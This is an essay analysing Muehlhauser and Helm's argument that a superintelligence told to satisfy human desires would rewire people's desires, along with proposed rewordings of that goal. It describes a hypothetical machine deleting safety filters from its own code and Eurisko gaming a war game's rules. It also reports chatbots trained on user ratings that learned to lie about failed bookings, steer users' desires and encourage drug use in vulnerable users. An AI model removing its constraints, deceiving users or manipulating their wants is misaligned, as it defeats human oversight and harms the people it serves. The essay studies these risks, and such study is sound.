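# Muehlhauser and Helm's Argument Against Making Desire Satisfaction the Goal of a Superintelligence

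## What is the chapter, and what did it set out to show?

*The Singularity and Machine Ethics* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, is a book chapter about what goal people could safely give to a machine far more capable than they are. It belongs to machine ethics, the study of how machines should behave and how to build them to behave that way. Muehlhauser and Helm consider several goals that sound harmless, such as giving people pleasure, sparing them suffering or satisfying their desires, and find that each could end in catastrophe. They argue that a machine told to satisfy human desires could do better by changing the desires than by improving the world. They take the failures of these goals as evidence that human values are complex and hard to specify, and finish by recommending a goal based on what people would value on reflection.

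Muehlhauser and Helm both worked at the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose stated mission was to make smarter-than-human intelligence benefit society. Muehlhauser was its executive director from 2011 to 2015 (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*), and Helm wrote on its blog about fundraising and advertising. In January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had just acquired the institute's yearly conference (MIRI 2013).

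*Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, collects twenty chapters on the prospect of machines or enhanced humans far more intelligent than present humans, and includes short replies to most of the chapters. Springer gave the book a 2012 copyright date but released it in April 2013, late enough for the chapter to carry the institute's new name. MIRI also distributes a version with minor changes, Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), which makes the same argument.

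### The machine

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a more intelligent successor, which could build a better one again. He called this an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Helm start from the view, which they credit to many researchers, that such a process could happen within the next century and produce a machine that nobody could stop. If its goal turned out to be badly chosen, people could not replace it with another, as they ordinarily would.

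Muehlhauser and Helm discuss a single machine for simplicity. They grant that several machines might become superintelligent at about the same time and compete for resources for decades, which could be even less predictable. They also leave out minds copied from human brains, which might have human motives.

The machine's goal takes the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number. The authors do not write out how the machine uses it, but the standard formula is short. Let *s* be a state of the world, *U(s)* its number, and *P(s | a)* the probability that *s* follows if the machine takes action *a*. The machine then takes the action for which this sum is largest:

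Σ *P(s | a)* · *U(s)*, added up over all states *s*.

The sum refers to the programmers' intentions only if they managed to write those intentions into *U*.

In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm exclude the reinforcement learners of the time, programs whose only goal is to collect as much reward as they can. Such a program may take control of its own reward signal and increase it, a failure known as wireheading. It may also never become superintelligent, because it has no model of itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. The exclusion matters to their argument because a wireheading program gets its score without doing the task, while the machine they have in mind raises its score only by changing the world. In each of their disasters, that machine achieves exactly the goal it has.

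Muehlhauser and Helm call this machine a "machine superoptimizer" rather than a "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with good qualities and tend to expect a very intelligent being to be honest or modest too. Some AI researchers do this as well. J. Storrs Hall had cited the lower crime rates of people with high IQs as partial evidence that machines may turn out more moral than humans. But when AI researchers speak of machine intelligence, they mostly mean the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, which is compatible with any goal. A superoptimizer need not be conscious. One with the goal of maximizing paperclips would be very good at making them, but that skill gives no reason to expect it to be honest, decide at some point that it had made enough, or give way to a moral argument.

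Muehlhauser and Helm shared a draft on the forum LessWrong as *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*. One reader promised to stop saying "superintelligence", while another thought the new term was over the top. The term helps the argument somewhat by discouraging readers from picturing a wise machine, which they would keep expecting to act sensibly.

### The Golem Genie

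Moral philosophers test theories by counterexample. One philosopher proposes an account of what is right, another describes a case in which it gives a repugnant answer, and the first revises or abandons the account. Muehlhauser and Helm compare this process to a merry-go-round. In their thought experiment the repugnant outcome actually happens, whereas in a seminar it would only count against the theory.

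Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that appears and announces it will return in fifty years. When it returns, you must give it a set of consistent moral principles, which it will enforce with great precision throughout the universe. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. Once it has a theory, it will enforce it until the end of time. They call it a Golem Genie, after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories does exactly what it is told with results nobody wanted, such as polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

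Two properties make the genie dangerous, superpower and literalness. Superpower means that it can reshape reality, and so achieves its goals by efficient methods that no human would have expected. Literalness means that it recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values, and lacks the common sense people use to fill gaps in an instruction. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, also by Muehlhauser, attributes both properties to any superintelligence. In the formula, superpower makes the list of available actions enormously long, and literalness means that the machine ranks them by *U* as written.

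One reader of the draft found the genie forced, and another pointed out that it drops out after a few paragraphs, since nearly all the tests concern the superoptimizer directly. Both complaints are fair, but the genie sets up the argument's structure. John Danaher, a philosopher writing for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, laid out that structure in two premises. First, if the best available moral theory has disastrous implications when followed strictly, a superintelligence that follows it will probably bring them about. Second, every available theory has at least one such implication. So even a machine that follows the best available moral theory could be disastrous. The first premise rests on the machine's superpower and literalness, and the second on the tests.

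Danaher was unsure about literalness, and mentioned a suggestion by the blogger Alexander Kruel that arguments of this kind ignore how programmers work, since they would presumably not do much further development on an AI that did bizarre things when following its rules. A real case points the other way, though one of the two authors found it too late to use and regretted this in the discussion of the *Draft*. In 1981 Doug Lenat gave his program Eurisko the rulebook of a naval war game in which each player designs a fleet on a fixed budget. Most players built something like a traditional navy. Eurisko built an astronomical number of small ships with powerful weapons, no defense and no ability to move, and it won easily. The next year the organizers added a score for the fleet's agility. Eurisko sank its own ships as soon as they took damage, which pushed the average back up, and it won again.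 Lenat called such solutions "socially horrifying". But literalness can look like talent while the stakes are low, and Lenat did not abandon the program after the first such solution, because it was winning.

### The tests

Muehlhauser and Helm begin with hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure. They try two definitions of pleasure, which a programmer would have to define first.

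Some researchers describe an emerging consensus in neuroscience that pleasure is something the brain adds to a sensation, rather than a sensation itself. A sensation is a pattern of neural activity, and it becomes pleasant when small brain regions called hedonic hotspots add a "pleasure gloss" to it. A superoptimizer with the goal of maximizing human pleasure could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to apply the strongest gloss to every sensation people have. Or it could alter brains so that the gloss attaches to one experience that is easy to provide, such as lying immobile on the ground. The harm here comes mostly from the machine's superpower, which lets it manipulate the hotspots directly. A weaker machine with the same goal would have to please people through food, music and medicine, and might seem beneficial.

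The other definition of pleasure is broader and counts anything that functions as a reward signal, in a brain or in a digital mind. The machine could then fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each raising its reward signal to the highest number it can hold. This outcome results mainly from the machine's literalness, because a counter in a minimal circuit qualifies as pleasure only by the wording of the definition. The machine's superpower lets it build trillions of these minds. Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they cannot predict exactly what such a machine would do. They conclude only that most people recoil from worlds like these, which suggests that pleasure is not the only thing people value.

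Muehlhauser and Helm give one sentence to negative utilitarianism, the view that the aim should be to minimize suffering. They say the machine would find a way to kill everyone painlessly, since without humans there is no human suffering, and they cite a 1958 paper by R. N. Smart for the objection. The problem comes from the machine's literalness, because a world without people fully satisfies the goal as stated. Its superpower matters less than in the case of pleasure, because killing everyone takes great power but nothing as delicate as rebuilding a brain.

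After testing desire satisfaction, Muehlhauser and Helm turn to rules. An obvious way to repair the last goal would be to minimize suffering *and* forbid killing, so it matters a great deal whether rules can work. Some of the difficulties are familiar from Isaac Asimov's stories about robots with three built-in laws. Two rules can conflict, so that the machine must break one of them. A list of rules may not cover every situation. Even one rule can be impossible to follow, as when a machine must never harm humans and every option, including doing nothing, harms someone. Danaher, in a second commentary for the IEET, was not much troubled by that last case, because no option is the right one in a true moral dilemma, so it is hard to say what the machine would be getting wrong.

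The larger problem arises if programmers add the rules outside the goal, as a filter that blocks certain actions. The filter keeps the machine from reaching states it ranks higher, so the best plan by its own ranking is one that removes the filter. It could delete the filter from its source code or build a new machine without it. This is a failure through superpower, because humans would have to out-think the superoptimizer for the filter to last.

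If the rule is instead part of the goal, the machine gains nothing by removing it, but someone has to define its terms. "Do not harm humans" requires a definition of harm, and if harm means pain in the neurological sense, the difficulties of defining pleasure return. The MIRI FAQ adds that if harm means pain, the machine could rewire people so that they feel none, and if harm means thwarting people's desires, it could rewire the desires. A list of forbidden acts would not help, because it could never be long enough. The FAQ compares it to a cake recipe made up of instructions such as not to use avocados. Rules inside the goal fail because the machine follows them literally. Moving a rule into or out of the goal therefore exchanges one weakness for another. This is the most useful result of the series, since it applies to any rule someone might propose as a patch.

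In the last approach in the series, programmers would show the machine many judged cases and let it work out the principles, instead of writing down what is right. Muehlhauser and Helm see two dangers. The machine may learn a pattern that happens to run through the examples but is not the one its teachers meant. This is a form of literalness, applied to training cases instead of a written rule. The second danger comes from superpower, because a superintelligent machine would change the world so much that the examples would offer little guidance.

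To illustrate the first danger, Muehlhauser and Helm quote a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well, even on pictures it had not seen before, but then failed on a fresh set. The earlier pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The story may well be a legend. The MIRI FAQ gives the weather the other way round, and nobody seems to have found a first-hand report. But mistakes of this type are common enough in machine learning that the point still holds.

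The lesson Muehlhauser and Helm draw from it is less well supported. They say a goal must be explicit to be safe, but the definitions of pleasure and harm were explicit, and they failed because the machine followed them. An explicit goal is easier to inspect, which is useful, but their own tests give no reason to think it is safe.

### What the authors concede

Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that they test only a handful of theories. They write that they "cannot show that every moral theory yet conceived" would have substantially unwanted consequences, and they list more than a dozen that they have no space to examine, including rule utilitarianism, virtue theories, contractarianism and Kant's ethics. They add in a footnote that they expect Kant's ethics to fail. They invite readers to apply the "machine superoptimizer test" to these and other theories, keeping superpower and literalness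 in mind. They do not reject every theory that judges actions by their consequences, since the approach they recommend is itself a kind of desire satisfaction theory.

In a reply that Eden and colleagues printed after the chapter, Jordi Vallverdú accepted the word "superoptimizer" but almost nothing else. He argued that every community has its own moral code, so there are no true values to discover and give to a machine. This objection does less harm to the tests than it might seem to, because Muehlhauser and Helm expressly decline to say whether morality has any foundation. A test requires only a description of what the machine would do and a reader who would hate the result.

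Danaher raised a deeper worry, about the standard of proof, in the second IEET commentary. Philosophers often reject a theory because of one far-fetched case, and he asked whether people who warn about AI are entitled to do the same. A machine that maximizes a utility function aims for the worlds that score highest. To condemn its goal, a critic therefore has to show that a terrible world would satisfy the goal and score higher than the good ones, after allowing for the resources each would take to build and maintain. One possible justification for relying on a single disastrous case is that a sufficiently powerful machine might eventually bring about any physically possible world, but a utility maximizer has no tendency to do that.

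## Why would a machine told to satisfy desires change the desires instead?

Muehlhauser and Helm come closest to meeting Danaher's standard of proof when they test desire satisfaction, because they compare two worlds and give reasons why the worse one would score higher. In the first, the machine builds and maintains a planet-wide utopia that caters to people's current desires. In the second, it alters people's brains so that they want only to lie quietly on the ground, and leaves them there. Muehlhauser and Helm think the machine would probably score higher with the second.

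Desire satisfaction is an attractive goal at first sight because the programmer can let people decide for themselves what matters, rather than deciding for them that it is pleasure.

### The premises

Muehlhauser and Helm make the argument in a few sentences. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. The machine's goal counts satisfied human desires, and nothing else adds to the score.
2. Desires are physical states of the brain, and the dopamine system, a set of circuits involved in reward and learning, produces them.
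3. The machine can alter brains precisely enough to replace one desire with another.
4. People who want only to lie on the ground cost far less to satisfy than people who want a utopia.
5. So the machine scores higher by changing people's desires than by supplying what they now want.

Let *D(s)* be the set of desires people have in state *s*. The machine tries to raise *U(s)*, which is how many of those desires come true in *s*. It can do so by changing the facts or by changing *D(s)*, and an increase counts the same either way.

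The second premise is stronger than the argument needs. If desires turned out to depend on other circuits as well, the machine would have to alter those too, but the conclusion would still follow. A critic could reject this step only by holding that no change to the brain could change what a person wants. The third premise follows from the machine's superpower.

Muehlhauser and Helm explain in a footnote what the first premise means by satisfying a desire, using a distinction from a 2010 work by Vogelstein. A desire is objectively satisfied when what the person wants happens, and subjectively satisfied when the person believes it has happened. Muehlhauser and Helm choose the objective sense, which rules out an easier disaster in which the machine simply persuades everyone that their wishes have come true.

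A desire is objectively satisfied when the world matches it, so the machine can satisfy desires by changing either the desires or the world. Someone who wants to lie on the ground and is lying there has what they want, and is right to think so. The machine therefore does not need to deceive anyone about the result. It might still deceive people to achieve it, perhaps to get them into an operating theatre, but a sufficiently powerful machine could manage without doing so.

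People rewired to want to lie quietly on the ground need not enjoy lying there. Neuroscientists distinguish wanting something from liking it, and one of the papers that Muehlhauser and Helm cite for their dopamine premise is about this distinction. Making people content doesn't help a machine satisfy more desires unless those people want to be content.

### Incoherence and conflict

Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why the rewired world would score higher. The first is that individual people have incoherent preferences. They cite a 1981 paper in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain programme. Another group got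 the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Most of this group chose the gamble. Someone whose preference changes with the wording wants each programme over the other, and no outcome can satisfy both preferences. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that the machine would do better to rewrite the source of the preferences.

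Their second reason is that people's desires conflict. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains another loses, so the machine cannot satisfy everyone who wants to win. It could remove the conflict by giving everyone desires that do not conflict, such as the desire to lie on the ground.

In support, Muehlhauser and Helm cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned in 2010 that an advanced AI might fulfil people's values "by changing our values", and that its designers should take care to prevent this. Chalmers was comparing two ways to give a machine human values. It could value the fulfilment of whatever people value, or it could value the things themselves, such as peace and scientific progress. The warning applies only to the first approach, where changing people's values also changes the machine's goal. The danger of the second is that people and the machine end up competing for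 the same things.

### Ana and Ben

A small example shows how much each reason matters. Ana wants to win Sunday's race outright, live alone, live with her sister, learn the cello and see Iceland. Ben also wants to win Sunday's race outright, and he wants a boat, a quiet street, fluent Portuguese and his father's recovery. Ana cannot live both alone and with her sister, and she and Ben cannot both win the race. Without changing anyone's desires, the machine can satisfy at most eight of the ten.

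The machine could also make two small changes, turning Ana's desire to live with her sister into a desire for a piano, and Ben's desire to win into a desire to come second. Or it could replace all of their desires, so that each of them wants to lie down, keep still, be quiet, look at the sky and stay put.

| World | Desires people have then | Satisfied | Of the original ten, satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
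| Best unaltered world | The original ten | 8 of 10 | 8 |
| Two desires replaced | Eight original, two new | 10 of 10 | 8 |
| All ten replaced | Ten new | 10 of 10 | 0 |

Because of incoherence and conflict, the machine can satisfy at most eight of the ten desires without altering anyone. This gives it a reason to replace the other two, and many readers would not greatly mind if Ben became happy to come second. It does not explain why the machine would go on to replace the remaining eight. Muehlhauser and Helm use both incoherence and conflict to explain why rewiring beats utopia, but the step from changing two desires to people lying on the ground depends on the fourth premise, about the resources each option takes.

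The machine's score does not count effort or resources, so a harder plan is worse only if it uses resources the machine could put to better use or is more likely to fail. Suppose that each ordinary desire the machine tries to fulfil has a 99% chance of coming true, since cello lessons and medical treatment sometimes fail, and that each desire to lie around has a 99.99% chance. The unaltered world then scores 7.92 on average, the lightly edited one 9.9 and the fully rewired one 9.999. The gap between the last two is tiny for Ana and Ben, but for eight billion people with five desires each, it comes to about 400 million satisfied desires. Even if the surgery had a one in five chance of leaving Ana and Ben with nothing they wanted, full rewiring would still average almost exactly 8, slightly more than leaving them alone.

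These probabilities are invented, and Muehlhauser and Helm offer no estimates of their own. The ranking is still plausible for any machine that could do the surgery, because warmth, food and a patch of ground are easier to guarantee than almost anything people now want. Muehlhauser and Helm also do not say whether the machine should maximize the total number of satisfied desires or the share of desires that are satisfied, but either goal would give it a reason to alter people. It could maximize the number by giving each person as many easy desires as a brain can hold, or the share by leaving each person with a single easy desire.

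### The missing premise

The rewired world scores ten only if the desires the machine creates count as much as the original ones. Muehlhauser and Helm do not state this premise, and the argument fails without it. If the machine scored every outcome by the ten desires Ana and Ben started with, full rewiring would score zero and be the worst of the three worlds. A light edit would score no higher than leaving their desires alone.

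The premise nonetheless fits the natural reading of the goal. "Satisfy human desires" sets no date by which a desire must have formed, and people ordinarily count new desires too. If a friend takes Ben sailing and he comes to love it, most people would say his wish for a boat matters as much as any older wish. A programmer who wanted the machine to discount the desires it created would have to write a rule that distinguished them from desires like Ben's.

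Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that human values are hard to specify, but this test supports that conclusion less well than their other tests do. The machine in the example knows all ten desires exactly and still rewires Ana and Ben, so better knowledge of what people want would not have helped. If anything, detailed knowledge of how the brain produces desires makes the rewiring possible.

They could reply that people also want to keep their own desires, and that the goal fails because it leaves this out. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a sixth desire, not to be rewired, and the machine correctly identifies it. The unaltered world now satisfies ten of their twelve desires. The rewired world satisfies all twelve, because the machine replaces the sixth desire along with the rest. Since the machine can edit any desire on the list, a ban on rewiring would have to be part of the scoring rule. That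 is still a problem of specification, but a more accurate list of what people want would not solve it.

### Influence on users

Nobody has built a machine that can rewire people, but researchers have tested whether systems trained on people's reactions learn to influence those people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In one set-up, a user asked for help booking a trip, and the booking tool failed where the user could not see it. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the chatbots learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

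The first tactic, lying about a booking, gives the user subjective satisfaction without the objective kind. The second, steering the user away from booking, changes the desire, and it proved harder to remove. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbots learned the second tactic instead of the first. This is a small version of what Muehlhauser and Helm describe, in which a machine prevented from deceiving people can still change what they want.

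In another set-up, only 2% of the simulated users would reward chatbots for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The chatbots learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect this.

The comparison with a superoptimizer has limits. These chatbots were rewarded for winning approval and had no written goal of satisfying desires, so they are closer to the reward-driven programs that Muehlhauser and Helm leave out of their argument. They also did not need a plan to change anyone's mind, because training reinforced whichever randomly sampled replies earned better ratings. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns, and no real person took part. Still, the experiment shows that rewarding chatbots for pleasing users can lead them to try to change those users, even when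 nobody has asked for that.

Ratings from real users are less one-sided. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could disempower them by distorting their picture of reality, their values or their actions. But when a conversation had actually distorted users' values or actions, the share of positive ratings was well below average. A system trained on such ratings would get mixed signals, at least as long as users could tell afterwards that something had gone wrong.

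*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that a chatbot can change what people want. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it warm and personal or cold and formal, and had 2,028 British adults talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, users of the warm versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than users of the cold ones. A single conversation had no clear effect on this inclination a month later.

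About 23% of the participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Four weeks with a warm version did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health. A machine that counted satisfied desires would still record a success each time one of these people came back for the conversation they now wanted. The researchers chose how warm each version was, so the experiment shows that such desires can be created, but not whether a system would learn to create them.

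Designers who infer desires from behaviour could easily miss the difference between desires a system found and desires it created. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a repeated choice may reflect earlier exposure as well as an independent preference, and that a user's next request to an assistant may partly reflect its previous replies. Unless someone prevents it, a system scored on such choices will count created desires in full, and Muehlhauser and Helm's missing premise would hold.

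Far more experiments deal with opinions, and in most of them the researchers tell the chatbot which view to argue for. Such experiments measure how well a machine can influence people when told to, but they cannot show whether it would do so to achieve some other goal. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers, among others, in almost 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and they were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. Their advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. Supplying information is very different from replacing a desire directly, since people can check information and ignore it.

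Covert influence has been much less effective. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The open chatbot had the user's attention from the start, whereas the covert one could argue only when the policy came up. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force people into a persuasive conversation.

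Experience outside the laboratory fits this. An American campaign used chatbots to text voters in the 2026 midterm elections, and only 1.7% replied, according to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, also found that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive.

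These results are a good reason to doubt that today's chatbots could quietly change what a whole population wants. They are weak evidence about a machine that can operate on brains, because the protection they reveal is people's freedom to ignore an argument or walk away from it. Persuasion can also be undone. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026), chatbots told to promote a conspiracy theory made people believe it more, and later corrections reversed the effect. A correction would not help Ana and Ben after the surgery, because they would have no false belief to correct.

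## Can the goal be reworded so that changing desires does not pay?

Caspar Oesterheld, then at the University of Bremen, argues that the goal needs no rewording. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, he recommends that machines follow preference utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. He argues that a machine strictly pursuing this goal would not produce outcomes that nobody wants, such as a dictatorship or the killing of people for their organs, which critics usually cite against proposed goals. On this reasoning, the machine should leave people's brains alone, since nobody now wants to spend life lying on the ground.

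Ana and Ben, the two people in the earlier example, show how far this defence goes. The machine can satisfy eight of their ten desires without altering them, or all ten if it replaces the desires with easier ones. Suppose each satisfied desire scores one point a year. Let the sixth desire that each of them has, not to be rewired, have a weight of *w*. Surgery frustrates both of these desires, which costs 2*w*, but it does so only once. The machine can then put an equally strong and easily satisfied desire in the place of each. From then on the rewired pair score two points a year more than they would have scored unaltered, so over *T* years rewiring changes the total by

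2*T* − 2*w*.

Oesterheld's defence therefore holds only if *w* is greater than the number of years counted. If Ana and Ben have fifty years left, each must mind the surgery more than fifty times as much as Ana wants to see Iceland. Many people would, but the machine can lengthen their lives and make the new desires stronger. As the philosopher Chris Heathwood notes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, most or all desire theorists agree that satisfying a stronger desire does a person more good. If the ten new desires each have a weight of 10, rewiring gains 92 points a year, and over fifty years *w* would have to exceed 2,300. Heathwood finds less agreement on whether it matters how long someone holds a desire. If duration does not matter, each desire scores once, and any *w* above 1 is enough to protect Ana and Ben unless the machine keeps giving them new desires, for example every morning.

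"Nobody wants that" is true before the surgery and false afterwards, so a lot depends on whether later desires count. In Oesterheld's own formal model they do. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) describes a world made of cells that change state by fixed rules. Any pattern of cells might be an agent. For each pattern *str* at each time step *i*, the model estimates how probable it is that the pattern has the utility function *u*, judging by how well the pattern serves *u* and how simple *u* is. The value of a whole history *h* is then

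Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ₛₜᵣ* Σ*ᵤ* *P(u | str at i)* · *u(h)*.

The sum covers, in Oesterheld's words, "all agents ever coming into existence", so it includes Ana at every moment after the surgery. It protects her earlier self more than a single penalty of *w* would, because each *u* ranks entire histories, so her objection to the surgery counts once for every step at which she held it. But her past has a fixed length, while the machine can keep adding future steps at which her desires are satisfied. Oesterheld concedes that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison between histories, and that this is hard to check because nobody can compute the sum.

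### Removing the objection first

Alexandra Zinke, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, treats the problem as one for preference utilitarianism itself, without involving machine ethics. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke argues that changing a preference instead of the world sometimes seems right. For example, a kind parent might try to interest a teenager in painting if she longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice. In another example, one partner wants a honeymoon by the sea and the other wants the mountains, but they can afford only one trip. The couple's desires are like Ana's and Ben's, which no machine could satisfy without altering them.

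An obvious objection is that people have preferences about their preferences, like Ana's wish not to be rewired. Zinke answers that anyone who wants to change her desires should start with the highest-order one, removing her wish to be left alone before her wish to see Iceland. If none is highest, because she has a further preference about every preference, they should change all of them at once. Zinke allows one exception, a preference that this very preference stay as it is. Removing that preference would violate it, but enough satisfaction elsewhere could outweigh the violation.

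Removing a desire can still frustrate it. Suppose that on Monday Ana wants nobody ever to rewire her. On Tuesday the machine removes this desire, and on Wednesday it removes the rest. Ana does not get the future without rewiring that she preferred on Monday, so her desire is frustrated unless a desire stops counting once its owner loses it. Some philosophers take a view of this kind, on which people gain nothing from getting what they no longer want. On that view, the rewiring frustrates no desire that counts, as was the case when the machine replaced Ana's and Ben's sixth desires along with the others.

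The view fits some desires badly. Someone who asks friends at the start of an evening not to give him his car keys later, whatever he says, wants them to refuse him even when he wants the keys. His request would be pointless if it lapsed when he changed his mind. The desire not to be rewired is similar, so it seems fairer to penalize the machine for frustrating it. But that leads back to 2*T* − 2*w*, where a long enough future outweighs any single penalty.

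Zinke uses a thought experiment, the "preference adjustment machine", to object to satisfying people by changing them. The machine deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and creates the strongest possible preference for whatever is the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, the machine's users passionately want it to have died on a Tuesday. If only the amount of satisfaction mattered, everyone should plug in and plug in everyone else. Muehlhauser and Helm's superoptimizer could satisfy people even more easily this way than by having them lie on the ground, because it would not need to provide ground for them to lie on.

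To rule this out, Zinke suggests a further principle that the machine should satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only where satisfying them is impossible. For Ana and Ben, the machine would satisfy eight of their desires and change the two that cannot come true, which is the result most readers would choose.

Zinke nonetheless doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify the principle. The natural reasons for it concern people's autonomy, identity, or role in forming their own preferences, rather than the amount of satisfaction. A programmer might adopt the principle anyway, since code needs no philosophical justification, but the machine's goal would then include something besides satisfying desires, which is roughly what Muehlhauser and Helm want to show. The programmer would also have to say which preferences are "actual". Including those Ana acquires next year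 would include any the machine gives her, while including only today's would mean the machine ignores any later change of mind.

### Judging the life or the desire

Zinke compares the adjustment machine to a case in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which he will always supply. If a good life is one with a large sum of satisfied desires, the drug improves yours, because it gives you a powerful new desire that is satisfied every day. Parfit contrasts this with counting only people's preferences about their lives as a whole, and most people would rather not be addicts, however many cravings they could satisfy.

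Judging whole lives stops the machine from raising its score with thousands of small desires, but it does not settle whose judgement counts. Ana's preference about her life as a whole is as much a product of her brain as her wish to learn the cello, so after surgery she might compare both lives and sincerely choose the one on the ground. Michael St. Jules (2024), in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, discusses a pill that makes a happy man abandon his husband, his friends and his career for a life of reading science. He would be more satisfied with that life by every measure, including his preferences about his life as a whole. St. Jules thinks taking the pill could still be worse for him if he does not want to take it. If he refuses, the man who would have been glad he took it never exists, so nobody's wishes go unmet.

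In *The Desire Machine*, Paul Forrester (2024) considers whether people should judge a change in their desires by the desires they have before it or those they have after it. If they use their earlier desires, almost every change looks like a mistake, because losing a desire usually makes it less likely to be satisfied. Adults should then never have given up what they wanted as children. If they use their later desires, a wish to take up woodworking is better than a wish to go to Mars, because it is easier to satisfy, and a wish for what has already happened is better still. By that reasoning, people should enter a machine like Zinke's.

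Forrester also rejects the compromise view that people should change their desires only in ways that make them more coherent. An adult's desires are not just a more coherent version of a five-year-old's, but growing up is not irrational. Coherence is also too easy, since someone with no desires has it. His own solution is to weight each satisfied desire by how fitting it is, meaning how much its object is worth wanting for that person. If Ana's and Ben's original desires have a weight of 1 and the desires to lie around have a weight of 0.1, the unaltered world scores 8 and the rewired one scores 1.

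This works, but somebody has to supply the weights. Rewiring becomes the better option again as soon as the machine finds ten easy desires with an average weight above 0.8, and it would search for them very thoroughly. Forrester accepts that his theory is no longer purely subjective. This is a bigger problem for a programmer, since desire satisfaction was attractive because nobody had to write down what is worth wanting.

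### Other ways to count

Two simpler changes to the scoring rule don't require such a list. The machine could count only the desires people had at the start, or it could subtract a point for each frustrated desire and give no points for satisfied ones. If we ignore the extra desires not to be rewired, Ana and Ben score as follows.

| What the machine counts | Unaltered | Two desires replaced | All ten replaced |
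|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied desires, whenever formed | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Satisfied desires from the original ten | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Frustrated desires, whenever formed | −2 | 0 | 0 |

If only people's original desires count, a machine gains nothing by changing them. Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, posted on the forum LessWrong by January 2010, discusses the drawback of this approach. Dai quotes a question that the user DanielLC asked on another forum in May 2007, five years before Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter: wouldn't it be much easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe? Dai says that a machine that adds up the utilities of everyone who ever exists might do that, or might kill everyone and create new people who are easier to please.

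Dai then tries counting only the people alive when the machine makes a decision. That group changes as people are born and die, so the machine's goal will change too. Judged by its present goal, a future in which it serves other people's wishes is worse, so it has a reason to rewrite itself to serve today's population forever. It has the same reason to keep serving the desires people have today. If Ben discovers next spring that he wants to run a bakery, the machine would help him only if his old desires happened to require it.

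One commenter answered that people alive now care about future generations, so a machine serving today's people would take those generations into account. This reduces the problem, but later people would still depend on how generous their ancestors were and on what those ancestors imagined their descendants would want.

Counting only frustrations does not prevent the original disaster, because the rewired world scores 0 and the unaltered one −2. A world in which Ana and Ben are in a coma and want nothing also scores 0, as does a world without them. Subtracting points for the desires the machine cuts short helps only for a while. If killing them painlessly frustrates all ten desires once, it loses ten points, whereas letting them live loses two points a year, so killing them scores higher over any period longer than five years. This is the objection to negative utilitarianism, with frustration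 in place of suffering.

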